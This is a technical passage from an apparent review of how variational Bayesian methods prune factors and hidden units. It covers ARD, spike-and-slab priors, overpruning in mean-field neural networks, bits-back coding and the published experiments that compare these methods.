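$$\ln\frac{\eta_{ik}}{1-\eta_{ik}} = \ln\frac{\pi_k}{1-\pi_k} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_{ik}^2}{\sigma_{ik}^2} + \ln \sigma_{ik}^2 + \langle\ln\alpha_k\rangle\right)$$

The first term on the right is the prior odds. The ratio $\mu^2/\sigma^2$ measures how clearly the loading differs from zero. The last two terms penalize flexibility by lowering the odds that the switch is open when the slab is much wider than the range of values consistent with the data.

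Suppose there are 100 samples, the noise precision is 1, the factor's values have a mean square of 1, and $\pi_k$ is 0.1. If $\langle\alpha_k\rangle$ is 1 and $\langle\ln\alpha_k\rangle$ is about 0, then $\sigma^2$ is 1/101, and the switch is more likely open than closed only if $\mu$ is at least three standard deviations from zero. The probability that it is open is 8% at two standard deviations and 97% at four. This threshold is much stricter than the one standard error required when maximising the evidence for a single weight under ARD.

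The factor's values are next. Each has variance $1/(1 + \sum_i \langle\tau_i\rangle\,\eta_{ik}(\mu_{ik}^2 + \sigma_{ik}^2))$, and its mean is a weighted sum of the remainders. The algorithm then re-estimates each noise precision from the squared errors that are left. The ARD step comes last:

$$\langle\alpha_k\rangle = \frac{a + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \eta_{ik}}{b + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \eta_{ik}\,(\mu_{ik}^2 + \sigma_{ik}^2)}$$

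Apart from $a$ and $b$, this is the expected number of open loadings divided by their total squared size. The sweeps continue until the ELBO stops rising. The result may be only a local optimum, so Foo and Shim start the algorithm from several random points and keep the run with the highest ELBO.

### What an empty factor looks like

Suppose that the other factors already explain everything except the noise, and that factor $k$'s loadings and values all have mean zero. The data set has 800 variables and 100 samples, and the noise precision is 1.

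Under plain ARD, every $\eta_{ik}$ is 1. While $a$ and $b$ are too small to matter, the last update reduces to

$$\langle\alpha_k\rangle_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \langle\alpha_k\rangle_{\text{old}} + \langle\tau\rangle \sum_j \langle f_{kj}^2\rangle$$

The precision therefore grows at every sweep. If it starts at 1 and the factor's values start at their prior, the first sweep raises it to 101 and the second adds about 11. Later additions are larger, because the factor's values move back towards their prior as the loadings shrink. Eventually the constant $b$ stops the growth, at a precision of about 5,900. With $a$ and $b$ at 0.00001, it would stop at about 63,000, so the final precision of an empty factor depends heavily on the hyperprior.

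Under the spike-and-slab prior, an empty factor can end in either of two states. In one, every switch is closed, so both sums in the ARD step are zero and $\langle\alpha_k\rangle$ returns to its prior mean, $a/b = 1$. The factor can't easily reopen, because the hyperprior is so spread out that $\langle\ln\alpha_k\rangle$ is about −994. This corresponds to an extremely wide slab and makes the log odds of each switch being open about −500.

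In the other state, the switches stay partly open and the precision grows as it does under plain ARD. As the slab narrows, an open loading becomes almost indistinguishable from a closed one, so the data no longer affect the switches and each $\eta_{ik}$ returns to $\pi_k$. In the example with $\pi_k = 0.1$, the precision stops growing at about 1,900.

The starting point determines which state the algorithm reaches. With these settings, the factor closes completely only if the expected number of open switches across all 800 loadings falls well below one. The ELBO is also higher in the partly open state. A $\pi_k$ of 0.1 implies about 80 open loadings, so closing all of them lowers the ELBO by 800 × ln(1/0.9), or 84, while the partly open state lowers it by only about 12. Fixing $\pi_k$ in advance therefore makes it harder for a factor to empty completely.

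| Factor | Mean precision | Probability that a switch is open | Expected squared length of the column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, plain ARD | 5,900 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Empty, switches closed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty, switches partly open | 1,900 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Real, with 60 loadings of variance 1 | about 1 | near 1 for most of the 60 | about 60 |

A high precision identifies an empty factor under plain ARD, but a fully closed spike-and-slab factor has the same precision as a real one, so a program that deleted only high-precision factors would keep it. The expected squared length of the factor's column is a safer test because it is close to zero in all three empty cases.

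### Recovering six known factors

Foo and Shim tested the algorithm on artificial data with 800 variables, 100 samples and six factors. One factor affected every variable, and the other five each affected between 7.5% and 50% of them, so the sparsest had about 60 nonzero loadings. They made three data sets, with signal-to-noise ratios of 1, 5 and 25, and ran the variational algorithm ten times on each. For comparison, they ran five chains of a Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler, which draws from the exact posterior if it runs long enough.

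At the middle noise level, every variational run converged in about 10 seconds, but two of the five sampling chains had not converged after more than two hours. The variational runs differed in quality, but the one with the highest ELBO was about as accurate as the best chain. Ten short variational runs are therefore a practical replacement for one long sampling chain, provided the run with the highest ELBO is a good one.

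At the lowest signal-to-noise ratio, all ten variational runs missed the sparsest factor. Three of the five chains missed it too, but the other two found it, so the data contained enough information to detect it. The experiment doesn't show whether the variational runs got stuck in poor local optima or whether the ELBO is higher without the factor. Starting a run from the true loadings and comparing its final ELBO with those of the other runs would help distinguish the two explanations.

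Foo and Shim gave both methods the correct number of sparse and dense factors, so their study tests whether the methods recover real factors but not whether they remove surplus ones. Their test on real data, which covered 16,069 genetic variants in 44 human tissues, has the same limitation because they used 26 factors, a number chosen by another method. Variational inference predicted the held-out 10% of entries only slightly worse than sampling did.

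### Removing surplus factors

Ghahramani and Beal did test removal, in *Variational Inference for Bayesian Mixtures of Factor Analysers*. Their model divides the data into clusters and fits a separate factor model, called an analyser, to each. As in Bishop's mixture, ARD replaces a search over combinations of factor counts. Six clusters with one to seven factors each give 117,649 combinations.

*Variational Bayesian Mixtures of Factor Analysers* reports a test on six synthetic clusters of 300 points in ten dimensions. The clusters had 7, 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1 real factors, and each analyser was given seven factors, so the correct result keeps 19 of the 42 factor loading columns. The algorithm found the number of clusters and the number of factors in each. The paper counts a factor as removed when its mean precision is above a threshold, which is a reliable sign of removal under plain ARD.

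With 64 points per cluster, the algorithm still found the right answer. With 32, it kept six factors instead of seven in the largest cluster and three instead of four in the next largest. With 16, it used only three analysers for all six clusters. Ghahramani and Beal attribute the losses to a lack of evidence in small samples. That may be only part of the explanation, because the real directions had about 100 times the variance of the noise, and the survival threshold of Bishop's algorithm would be only 2.9 for 32 points in ten dimensions. The variational version may therefore prune more harshly than Bishop's, although the comparison is inexact because the variational version also has to find the clusters.

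The thesis chapter also applies the method to 7,000 images of handwritten digits, each 8 × 8 pixels. Each analyser could have up to six factors, and none needed more than five. Bishop's mixture had hardly pruned on images of the same size, but it had only six components, while this model used 92, many of which each covered one style of writing a single digit. A component with less variation to describe needs fewer factors, so the number that survive depends on how the rest of the model divides up the data.

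In *A note on variational Bayesian factor analysis* (2009), Zhao and Yu report two faults in this variational treatment and a related one. Both penalise extra factors too heavily, yet fail to suppress redundant factors when the noise is low. These faults can occur together because a penalty on the total number of factors can be too high even if the algorithm has trouble emptying a particular column.

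Their standard for "too heavily" was the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which scores a model with $k$ factors by its best log likelihood minus a penalty:

$$\mathrm{BIC}(k) = \ln p(y \mid \hat\theta_k) - \frac{D(k)}{2}\ln N, \qquad D(k) = d(k+2) - \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

Here $D(k)$ is the number of free parameters for $d$ variables, excluding those that only rotate the factors. A mean-field fit with unrestricted loadings is likely to be penalized for these rotation parameters anyway, because it treats loadings and factor values as independent and so must specify one rotation precisely. With six factors and 100 samples, the extra penalty would be roughly 15/2 × ln 100, or about 35.

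A fixed hyperprior may contribute to the trouble at low noise. In the empty-factor example under plain ARD, the prior precision stops at about 67 times the data's contribution to each loading's precision. If the noise variance falls from 1 to 0.01, the ratio drops to about 11. The prior then constrains the loadings much less, and a surplus factor can fit noise more easily.

Zhao and Yu proposed a different variational treatment to correct both faults, so they do not seem inherent in variational inference. *Choosing the number of factors in factor analysis with incomplete data* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2022) supports this by showing that, for large samples, the variational bound approaches a criterion very similar to BIC. This criterion penalises each variable's parameters according to how often that variable was observed, and it leaves out the rotation parameters. With no missing data,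 it is the same as BIC. The bound should therefore select the right number of factors if the data come from a factor model and there are enough of them. In small samples, the choice can still depend on details of the variational treatment.

### Equivalent models with different answers

One such detail is how the modeller parameterises the loadings. In the usual form, the factors have variance 1 and the loadings can have any size. Alternatively, the loading columns can be orthogonal and have length 1, with a separate variance for each factor. Both forms can produce the same distributions over the data, so BIC chooses the same number of factors for both.

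The choice of parameterization does affect variational inference. In extensive simulations, Tu and Xu (2011), in *Parameterizations make different model selections*, found that variational inference chose the number of factors clearly better with the second parameterization. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Learning local factor analysis versus mixture of factor analyzers*, found the same advantage in mixture models, on artificial data and on images of faces and digits.

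The likelihood is the same in both cases, so this suggests that the number of surviving factors is not simply a property of the data. It does not prove that the mean-field approximation is responsible, because the two forms put priors on different quantities, and their exact evidence could also be highest at different numbers of factors. Settling this would require computing the exact evidence under each prior, or matching the priors before comparing the approximations.

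Tu and Xu also found that tuning the constants of the priors by variational inference made the choice of the number of factors worse. Ghahramani and Beal's method includes such a step, which sets the hyperprior's mean to the average precision across factors. When surplus factors have very high precisions, this mean rises and the hyperprior does less to stop those precisions from growing.

### Priors that expect later factors to be small

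ARD treats all factors alike before it sees the data. Many newer priors give the columns an order instead and shrink later ones more strongly, so that the model can in principle have infinitely many factors. In March 2026, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian factorization via L_{1/2} shrinkage*, proposed a simple prior of this kind:

$$p(l_{ik} \mid \lambda_k) = \frac{\lambda_k^2}{4}\exp\left(-\lambda_k |l_{ik}|^{1/2}\right), \qquad \lambda_k \sim \text{Gamma}\left(15 + k^{2.3},\ k^{-0.7}\right)$$

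A larger $\lambda_k$ pulls the loadings of column $k$ closer to zero. The prior mean of $\lambda_k$ is 16 for the first column and about 1,075 for the tenth. With data on $d$ variables, the first parameter of the gamma distribution becomes $2d + 15 + k^{2.3}$. For 1,000 variables, the $2d$ term is 2,000, while the prior adds only about 56 for the fifth column but about 8,100 for the fiftieth. The fitted loadings therefore mostly determine the strength of shrinkage in the early columns, while the prior mostly determines it in the last ones. A late column can stay empty because of the prior, even when the data have not ruled it out.

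Liu and colleagues tested the prior on artificial data with five real factors. Two thirds of the loadings were zero and the rest were random values between 0 and 1. Most methods started with 50 factors, and the researchers repeated each test 50 times. The table gives the average number of factors that each method kept.

| Prior and fitting method | 100 samples, 1,000 variables | 500 samples, 1,000 variables | 500 samples, 5,000 variables |
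|---|---|---|---|
| $L_{1/2}$, sampling | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| $L_{1/2}$, variational | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Multiplicative gamma process, sampling | 5.00 | 5.10 | 5.06 |
| Multiplicative gamma process, variational | 5.58 | 7.00 | 7.26 |
| Cumulative shrinkage process, sampling | 4.94 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Spike-and-slab lasso, most probable values | 6.72 | 42.16 | 50.00 |

With the new prior, both fitting methods found exactly five factors in every setting. On the largest data set, the variational version took 128 seconds on a laptop and the sampler took 7,480.

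The multiplicative gamma process, an older prior that also shrinks later columns more, gives the most direct evidence of the variational approximation's effect. Sampling kept about five factors, while variational inference kept up to seven, so here the approximation left surplus factors in the model instead of removing real ones. The comparison is imperfect because Liu and colleagues had to start the variational program at 30 factors, above which it became unstable. The program's error also grew with more data, as did the error of the spike-and-slab lasso, which kept all 50 factors on the largest data set.

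The counts also depend on a rule for deciding when a column is empty. Except for the spike-and-slab lasso, these methods never set a loading to exactly zero. Liu and colleagues therefore counted a factor if the 95% credible interval of at least one of its loadings excluded zero. (A 95% credible interval is a range that contains the loading with 95% posterior probability.) A column with 5,000 loadings has 5,000 chances to meet this criterion. Mean-field approximations tend to make credible intervals too narrow, which could explain some of the extra factors under the multiplicative gamma process.

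All five real factors were also strong. With 1,000 variables, the expected squared length of each column was about 111, while the noise variance of each variable was about 1 or less. The simulations therefore show that several methods can remove dozens of surplus columns, but not whether those methods would keep a weak factor.

Finding the correct number of factors did not guarantee the best estimate of the covariance between variables. With 100 samples, the multiplicative gamma process fitted by sampling kept exactly five factors, the correct number, and had a covariance error of 134. Its variational version kept more factors but had a smaller error, 124. The spike-and-slab lasso had the smallest error, 88, although it kept 6.72 factors on average.

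## The view that the approximation decides: pruning as a side effect

When a variational method learns the prior precisions, it can raise the ELBO either by increasing the evidence or by making the posterior easier to approximate, which narrows the gap between the ELBO and the evidence. Switching off a component narrows this gap because the posterior of a component with no effect is its prior. Some pruning may therefore come from the approximation rather than the data. Researchers call it overpruning when the method removes components that the exact posterior would keep or leave uncertain.

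MacKay raised this possibility in a 2001 note, *Local Minima, Symmetry-breaking, and Model Pruning in Variational Free Energy Minimization*. The variational free energy is the ELBO with its sign reversed. Raiko (2001), in *Pruning*, connected the effect to the approximation's assumption that parameters are independent. When there are too few data to determine every parameter, the posterior is almost as wide as the prior in some directions. A model that can rotate its factors tends to align those directions with individual parameters, because an approximation with independent parameters is most accurate when they are aligned. In the exam example with one real factor, this favours the loading columns $a$ and $0$ over two equal columns.

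### A single reading

A very small model shows how independence can cause a deletion. Suppose the model explains one reading $y$ as a loading $a$ times a factor value $b$, plus noise, and all three have mean zero and variance one. The mean-field approximation gives $a$ and $b$ independent Gaussian distributions. For a positive reading, both have the same mean $m$ and variance $v$, and the updates settle when

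$$v = \frac{1}{m^2 + v + 1}, \qquad m = v\,y\,m$$

One solution is always $m = 0$. A nonzero mean requires $v = 1/y$, which gives $m^2 = y - 1 - 1/y$, and this is positive only if $y$ is above 1.62. For any smaller $y$, the approximation sets the expected value of $ab$ to exactly zero.

The exact posterior doesn't do this for any nonzero reading. At $y = 1$, its expected value for $ab$ is about 0.32. A positive reading makes $a$ and $b$ more likely to have the same sign, but doesn't determine which sign. Independent distributions can represent this agreement only by favoring one sign for both, and for a small reading the improvement in fit is smaller than the extra KL penalty.

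Mean-field approximation causes pruning when a model multiplies unknowns together, as factor models and neural networks do. Underestimating variances isn't enough to cause it, because in a regression with fixed features and fixed precisions the approximation still gets the posterior mean right and doesn't push any weight to zero.

ARD would also learn the prior variance of one of the two unknowns. Under the exact evidence, the component survives only if the reading is more than one noise standard deviation from zero, as with a single regression weight. Under the mean-field approximation, the threshold is about 2.2 standard deviations, so readings between 1 and 2.2 lead it to prune a component that the exact evidence would keep. The stricter rule has the advantage that pure noise passes it less than 3% of the time, compared with 32% for the exact test.

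### Thresholds for principal component analysis

The figure of 2.2 comes from a general formula that Nakajima, Sugiyama and Babacan gave in *On Bayesian PCA* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2011). They compared several ways of fitting the same PCA model and worked out how strong a direction must be for each method to keep it. As before, $\lambda/s^2$ is the sample variance along a direction divided by the noise variance, and $r$ is the number of variables per data point.

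Pruning needs neither ARD nor an informative prior. Making the prior on the loadings flat removes ARD altogether. With this prior, a method that finds the single best value of every unknown keeps all the directions, as classical PCA does. A method that averages over the factor values but still finds the best loadings removes any direction with a ratio below 1. A mean-field method that averages over both removes any direction with a ratio below the larger of 1 and $r$.

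Nakajima and colleagues attribute this to the model itself. Many combinations of loadings and factor values give the same product, and averaging over them acts as a penalty even when the prior is flat. In the single-reading example, the priors on $a$ and $b$ are bell curves, but the prior on their product $ab$ has a sharp peak at zero. The exact posterior has this peak too, so exact inference also shrinks weak components, while the mean-field approximation sets them to zero.

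With ARD, the method that averages only over factor values breaks down, because the best prior variance is always zero. This is the same fault as the infinitely deep minimum in the penalty behind Bishop's algorithm. Mean-field inference avoids it by averaging over the loadings as well. For a factor to survive, its ratio must then exceed $(1+\sqrt{r})^2$, which is the noise limit from Hoyle's formula, and the ELBO must be higher with the factor than without it. For ten variables and a known noise variance, the two conditions together give these thresholds:

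| Data points | Largest ratio from noise alone | Ratio needed in Bishop's algorithm | Ratio needed in the mean-field method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.91 | 3.73 | 3.56 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 1.86 | 2.04 |
| 300 | 1.40 | 1.44 | 1.59 |
| 1,000 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.33 |

With 300 points, Bishop's algorithm keeps a direction with a ratio of 1.5, while the mean-field method prunes it. The data, the model and the prior are the same, so the difference must come from the fitting method. This is the clearest case for the view that the approximation determines which directions are pruned.

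However, the thresholds have a rationale. Nakajima and colleagues point out that the mean-field threshold under a flat prior equals the average contribution of pure noise, so that method removes only directions no stronger than average noise. They consider this reasonable, and note that averaging only over factor values badly overfits the noise when variables greatly outnumber data points.

Their formulas apply to a simplified method that treats every column of loadings and every set of factor values as independent. The ordinary variational method assumes only that the loadings as a whole are independent of the factor values. On seven real data sets, the number of dimensions kept by the two methods never differed by more than one. Both kept 56 of 64 dimensions on a set of handwritten digits, and on a chart data set with 60 variables they kept 10 and 11. The extra independence assumptions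 therefore hardly matter. But both methods still assume that loadings are independent of factor values, and that assumption causes the deletion in the single-reading example. Their agreement therefore can't show what the exact posterior would do.

### How a neural network loses hidden units

In a neural network, a hidden unit's effect on the output depends on its outgoing weight multiplied by a function of its incoming weights. Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, explain how this leads a mean-field method to remove the unit. Take a network with one hidden layer and one output,

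$$f(x) = \sum_j v_j \tanh(w_j \cdot x)$$

where $w_j$ holds the incoming weights of unit $j$ and $v_j$ is its outgoing weight. If $v_j$ is zero, the unit has no effect on the output, so the data contain no information about $w_j$. By Bayes' rule, the posterior of the incoming weights is then the same as their prior:

$$p(w_j \mid v_j = 0, y) = \frac{p(y \mid w_j, v_j = 0)\,p(w_j)}{p(y \mid v_j = 0)} = p(w_j)$$

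The approximation can match this exactly by returning the incoming weights to their prior, and their KL penalty disappears.

The amount saved can be large. For one weight with posterior mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance one, the penalty is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right)$$

For a weight with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, this is 2.31 nats (units of natural-log probability). Thirteen such weights total 30 nats.

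The outgoing weight has to be close to zero with very little uncertainty. The incoming weights are now random draws from the prior, so the unit's activation is random too, and an uncertain outgoing weight would pass that randomness on to the predictions. With a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, the outgoing weight has a KL divergence of 4.1 nats from the prior. In an active unit, where it has the same mean and standard deviation as the incoming weights, the divergence is 2.3 nats. Switching the unit off still reduces the total divergence by about 28 nats, because the incoming weights then match the prior and contribute nothing. The unit stays active only if it improves the expected log likelihood by more than that.

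Most of the reduction comes from the incoming weights, which usually far outnumber the outgoing ones. Trippe and Turner see the pruning as an example of variational methods' known bias towards parameter values for which the bound is tight. They cite *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time series models* (Turner and Sahani, 2011) for the general effect.

### The Boston housing experiment

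Trippe and Turner fitted networks with 50 hidden units to six small regression problems. One was Boston Housing, which has 506 records and 13 inputs. A saving of 28 nats there is only about 0.06 nats per record, so a unit could make a small real improvement to every prediction and still be pruned.

The mean-field fit switched off 39 of the 50 units. Their outgoing weights had narrow posteriors centred near zero, and the posteriors of their incoming weights had returned to the prior. The ELBO rose steadily during training, but the network's predictions first improved and then became somewhat worse, on the training data as well as the test data. Worse predictions on the training data indicate underfitting, so the pruning did more than prevent overfitting.

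Trippe and Turner also compared the mean-field method with three others. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling. A restricted version of mean-field fixes the variance of every weight, so it can't make an outgoing weight confidently zero while leaving the incoming ones uncertain. A more flexible, full-covariance version allows correlations between weights in the same layer. The table gives the average log likelihood per test example on three of the six data sets. Higher values are better.

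| Data set | HMC | Mean-field, fixed variances | Mean-field, learned variances | Full covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | −2.27 | −2.54 | −2.62 | −2.89 |
| Energy | −0.93 | −0.58 | −0.57 | −1.16 |
| Yacht | −1.62 | −0.70 | −1.00 | −2.26 |

On Boston Housing, HMC did clearly better than the network that lost 39 units. On the energy and yacht data, mean-field did better than HMC, which is hard to explain if overpruning always does serious damage. The HMC scores came from an earlier study, so other differences in the set-up may have affected the comparison. The fixed-variance version did well overall, but its advantage over ordinary mean-field was small except on the yacht data.

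The full-covariance results are surprising because a more flexible family can get closer to the posterior. They may partly reflect a training problem. Trippe and Turner trained the two mean-field versions with a technique that reduces the noise in the gradient estimates, which they couldn't use for the full-covariance version.

Their simulation is better evidence about the cause. They drew the weights of a 50-unit network from the prior, used it to generate 5, 25 or 100 noisy data points, and fitted the same kind of network, starting from the true weights with very little uncertainty. Although the model was right and the starting point excellent, the fit still switched off many units as its uncertainty about the weights grew, and it switched off more when there were fewer data points. The fitted functions turned into a few steps, one for each surviving unit.

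The approximation concentrates the extra units' outgoing weights near zero, although with five data points and a prior variance of one, the exact posterior should be very wide for most of those weights. Someone who thinks the data determine how many units remain could reply that a small sample supports fewer units, just as Bishop's algorithm keeps fewer factors in small samples. That reply would be good if the fit only left the extra units out of a summary, but it doesn't explain why the approximation gives their weights so little uncertainty.

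### Units that never recover

Training can also remove units that could have become useful. Early in training, a unit may not have learned anything useful yet, so the program reduces its outgoing weight. The incoming weights then have little effect on the output, so they learn little. As Raiko explains, a dead neuron is therefore a local minimum of the cost, and it won't become useful again. In the regression setting, by contrast, Faul and Tipping's test can restore a deleted feature whenever that would raise the evidence. VAEs have a similar problem with posterior collapse, and *Tackling Over-pruning in Variational Autoencoders* (2017) reports that inactive units are almost impossible to revive.

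Changing the prior may help. *Robust Learning of Parsimonious Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives each unit an on-off switch with a learned probability, and adds a hyperprior that pushes the switch's prior probability to 0 or 1 without pruning units too early. But in Trippe and Turner's simulation, the fit started from the true weights and still pruned heavily, so protecting units early in training wouldn't completely solve the problem.

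### Very wide networks ignore the data

The penalty on incoming weights dominates in a very wide network. Coker, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, proved that the average prediction of a mean-field network goes to zero at every input as the number of hidden units $K$ goes to infinity. The exact posterior instead approaches a Gaussian process, a standard model for smooth functions, whose predictions do follow the data.

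The theorem applies to a network with one hidden layer and one output. The activation function is the error function, an S-shaped curve much like tanh. All the weights have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero, and the prior variance of each outgoing weight is proportional to $1/K$, which keeps the spread of the network's predictions the same at any width. The noise is Gaussian, the outcomes have mean zero, the data set stays fixed as the network grows, and the approximation must maximise the ELBO.

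The proof has three steps:

1. If the approximation equals the prior, the KL penalty is zero and the ELBO doesn't depend on $K$. The best ELBO is therefore at least this high at every width.
2. The log likelihood has an upper limit, because the noise variance is fixed. The best approximation's KL penalty must therefore stay below some constant $C$, whatever the width. If the prior variance of the outgoing weights is exactly $1/K$, their penalty includes $\frac{K}{2}\sum_k \mu_k^2$, where $\mu_k$ is the mean of outgoing weight $k$. So $\sum_k \mu_k^2$ can be at most $2C/K$.
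3. The same limit restricts the means of the incoming weights. Each unit's average activation depends on those means, so the sum of the squared average activations also stays below a constant. The average prediction is the sum of each $\mu_k$ times the corresponding average activation, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that this sum shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{K}$.

The exact posterior can avoid this because it allows incoming and outgoing weights to depend on each other. Each weight can remain almost as uncertain as it was under the prior, as long as the combinations fit the data. Under a mean-field approximation, a hidden unit with a symmetric distribution over its incoming weights has an average activation of zero and adds nothing to the average prediction. To make the unit useful, the approximation has to move the incoming weights away from the prior, which increases the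 KL penalty for each unit used.

In line with this explanation, Coker and colleagues note that a network with random, fixed incoming weights doesn't have the problem. In such a network, extra units add no penalty on incoming weights.

In experiments with 125 to 32,000 hidden units, the average prediction moved towards zero as the width increased. The data sets were small: two points, 20 points from a noisy sine wave, and 27 winning times from Olympic marathons. Networks with tanh and ReLU activations behaved similarly, although the theorem doesn't cover them. Coker and colleagues also conjecture that the whole approximate posterior converges to the prior, but at the widths they tested, the variance of the predictions was still far from its prior value.

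The theorem describes a limit, so it doesn't determine how much a network with 50 units will underfit. It also doesn't directly cover ARD, because it fixes the prior variances in advance. ARD could give a few outgoing weights prior variances much larger than $1/K$ and switch off the rest. That might let the network fit the data, but it would do so by becoming narrow.

### Variational dropout as a pruning method

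Overpruning can look like a success if the aim is to make a network smaller. Dropout randomly removes units or weights at each training step so that the network doesn't depend too much on any one of them. Variational dropout treats this noise as an approximate posterior and can learn a separate noise level for each weight. A weight with mean $\theta$ has variance $\alpha\theta^2$, where $\alpha$ corresponds to a drop probability of $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, which is 50% when $\alpha$ is 1 and 95% when $\alpha$ is 19.

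In 2017, Molchanov, Ashukha and Vetrov found that many drop probabilities moved towards 1 during training. A weight with a drop probability near 1 is almost all noise, so an engineer can delete it. Molchanov and colleagues described this as sparsity, but Trippe and Turner suggest it may be overpruning instead.

Trippe and Turner make the same suggestion about a 2015 result by Blundell and colleagues, who trained a variational network to recognise handwritten digits. Removing 98% of its weights raised the error only from 1.24% to 1.39%. This is a good result for compression and fair evidence that the trained network made little use of those weights. It doesn't show that the weights couldn't have helped the network model the data, because the training method may have prevented the network from using them. Testing this would require comparing the pruned network with one of the same original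 size trained by a method that doesn't encourage pruning. Trippe and Turner also note that Blundell and colleagues' network did no better than a simpler dropout method with fixed noise, so learning the variances had no clear benefit for accuracy.

### The penalty in the exact evidence

Defenders of pruning can point out that exact Bayesian inference also penalises complexity. MacKay, in comments reproduced in *david mackay and occams razor* (2011), describes the marginal likelihood as the best-fit likelihood multiplied by an "Occam factor", which is small when the data rule out most of what the prior allowed. If the exact posterior gave 13 incoming weights independent distributions with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, its penalty would be the same 30 nats. The size of the penalty therefore can't prove that the approximation is at fault. It is at fault when the exact posterior can fit the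 data with a smaller penalty, for instance through dependence between the weights.

Symmetry creates another difference between the exact evidence and the ELBO. Swapping two hidden units leaves the network's function unchanged, and so does reversing the signs of all the weights of one tanh unit. With 50 distinct active units, the exact posterior therefore has $50! \times 2^{50}$ equivalent peaks. The exact evidence includes all of them, while a mean-field approximation usually describes only one. If the peaks don't overlap, this lowers the ELBO by 183 nats relative to the evidence. With only 11 active units, the loss is about 49 nats. The ELBO therefore favours the smaller network by an extra 134 nats, or 3.4 nats for each pruned unit. This per-unit bias towards pruning is small compared with the 28 nats saved by switching off one unit in the earlier example.

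Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, consider it an advantage to ignore the extra peaks. In practice a modeller uses only one of the equivalent solutions, so a model's exact evidence may include credit for symmetries that nobody uses. They prefer to read the ELBO as the length of a message, which gives it a meaning beyond being a bound on the evidence.

In bits-back coding, a sender transmits a data set using a model that the receiver also has. The sender draws parameter values from the approximation $q$, encodes them using the prior, and then encodes the data using those values. Choosing the values at random would normally waste space, but the sender can let a second message determine the choice. After decoding the data, the receiver runs the same learning algorithm, recovers $q$ and reads the second message from the choices. Subtracting the length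 of the second message gives the net length needed to send the data, which equals the negative ELBO, apart from a constant for the precision of the data.

In these terms, a hidden unit is worth keeping if it shortens the message. Leaving it out saves the 30 nats (about 43 bits) for its incoming weights. Honkela and Valpola suggest testing a part of a model by setting it to zero and checking whether the message becomes shorter. This test slightly favours keeping the part, because the rest of the model might make up for its absence after more training, so they also remove parts when the message would become only a little longer.

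They tested this view on magnetic recordings of brain activity from 122 channels, using a model that explains the recordings as a mixture of independent sources. Among models with different numbers of sources, those with around 55 gave the shortest messages. The best run started with 70 sources and pruned 17, leaving 53. Pruning therefore gave nearly the same answer as a search over model sizes, which is good evidence that the ELBO required the pruning and that the run hadn't just got stuck.

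But both methods used the same kind of approximation, so their agreement doesn't show that the exact evidence would also favour about 55 sources. That count also may not match the number of real sources in the brain. The model couldn't represent how signals change over time, so it used some sources to describe short stretches of the recording. Honkela and Valpola expected such sources to persist with more data, because they shorten the message.

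The coding argument justifies pruning given a particular approximation to the posterior. The approximation lengthens the message by exactly its KL divergence from the posterior, so a better approximation could make it worthwhile to keep a unit that a poorer one removed. If pruning a unit shortens the message, the unit isn't worth keeping under that approximation, but the data may still support it.

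### Checking with a better approximation

A better approximation should remove roughly the same components if the data cause the pruning, but many of them should return if the approximation causes it. Modellers have long had more flexible approximations. Barber and Bishop, in *Ensemble learning in Bayesian neural networks*, identified the diagonal covariance matrix of the original variational method as a limitation, since it can't represent correlations between weights.

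Existing comparisons give mixed evidence that the approximation causes pruning. In the single-reading example, exact inference restores components that mean-field removes. Some of Foo and Shim's sampling chains also recovered a factor that the variational runs missed. But under Liu and colleagues' multiplicative gamma process, sampling kept fewer factors than variational inference did. For neural networks, Trippe and Turner compared the predictions of several methods but counted pruned units only for mean-field. They also tuned the prior separately for each variational method, so differences between those methods don't come from the approximation alone.

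A cleaner experiment on Boston Housing would use the same prior for mean-field and HMC, and run HMC until several chains agreed. It would then remove each unit in each posterior sample and record how much the predictions changed. If about 39 of the 50 units made almost no difference in a typical sample, the data would support the pruning. Averaging each outgoing weight over the samples would be misleading, because the hidden units are interchangeable and their signs can flip, so every average would be zero even if all 50 units were active in every sample.

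## The view that relevance changes from input to input

ARD gives each component one relevance, averaged over the whole data set, which can be low for a component that matters a great deal on a few inputs. In Bishop's setting of 300 points in ten dimensions, suppose a factor moves three points by five noise standard deviations and leaves the other 297 alone. The sample variance along its direction is then only about 1.25 times the noise variance. Bishop's algorithm requires a ratio of 1.44, so it deletes the factor, even though the three points lie far outside the noise. A weak factor that typically moves every point by half a noise standard deviation gives the same ratio. A model with Gaussian factors can't distinguish the two cases, because its likelihood depends on the data only through their means and covariances.

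### More features than dimensions

Rarely active features may be normal in neural networks, because they let a layer store more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this with small networks that compress a list of feature values $x$ into fewer numbers and then try to recover it:

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Each feature was zero with a chosen probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A network with two hidden dimensions, trained on five features that were usually nonzero, stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three, much as PCA would. When the features were mostly zero, the network stored more than two by letting their directions overlap. Without the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, a network stored only as many features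 as it had dimensions, however rare the features were.

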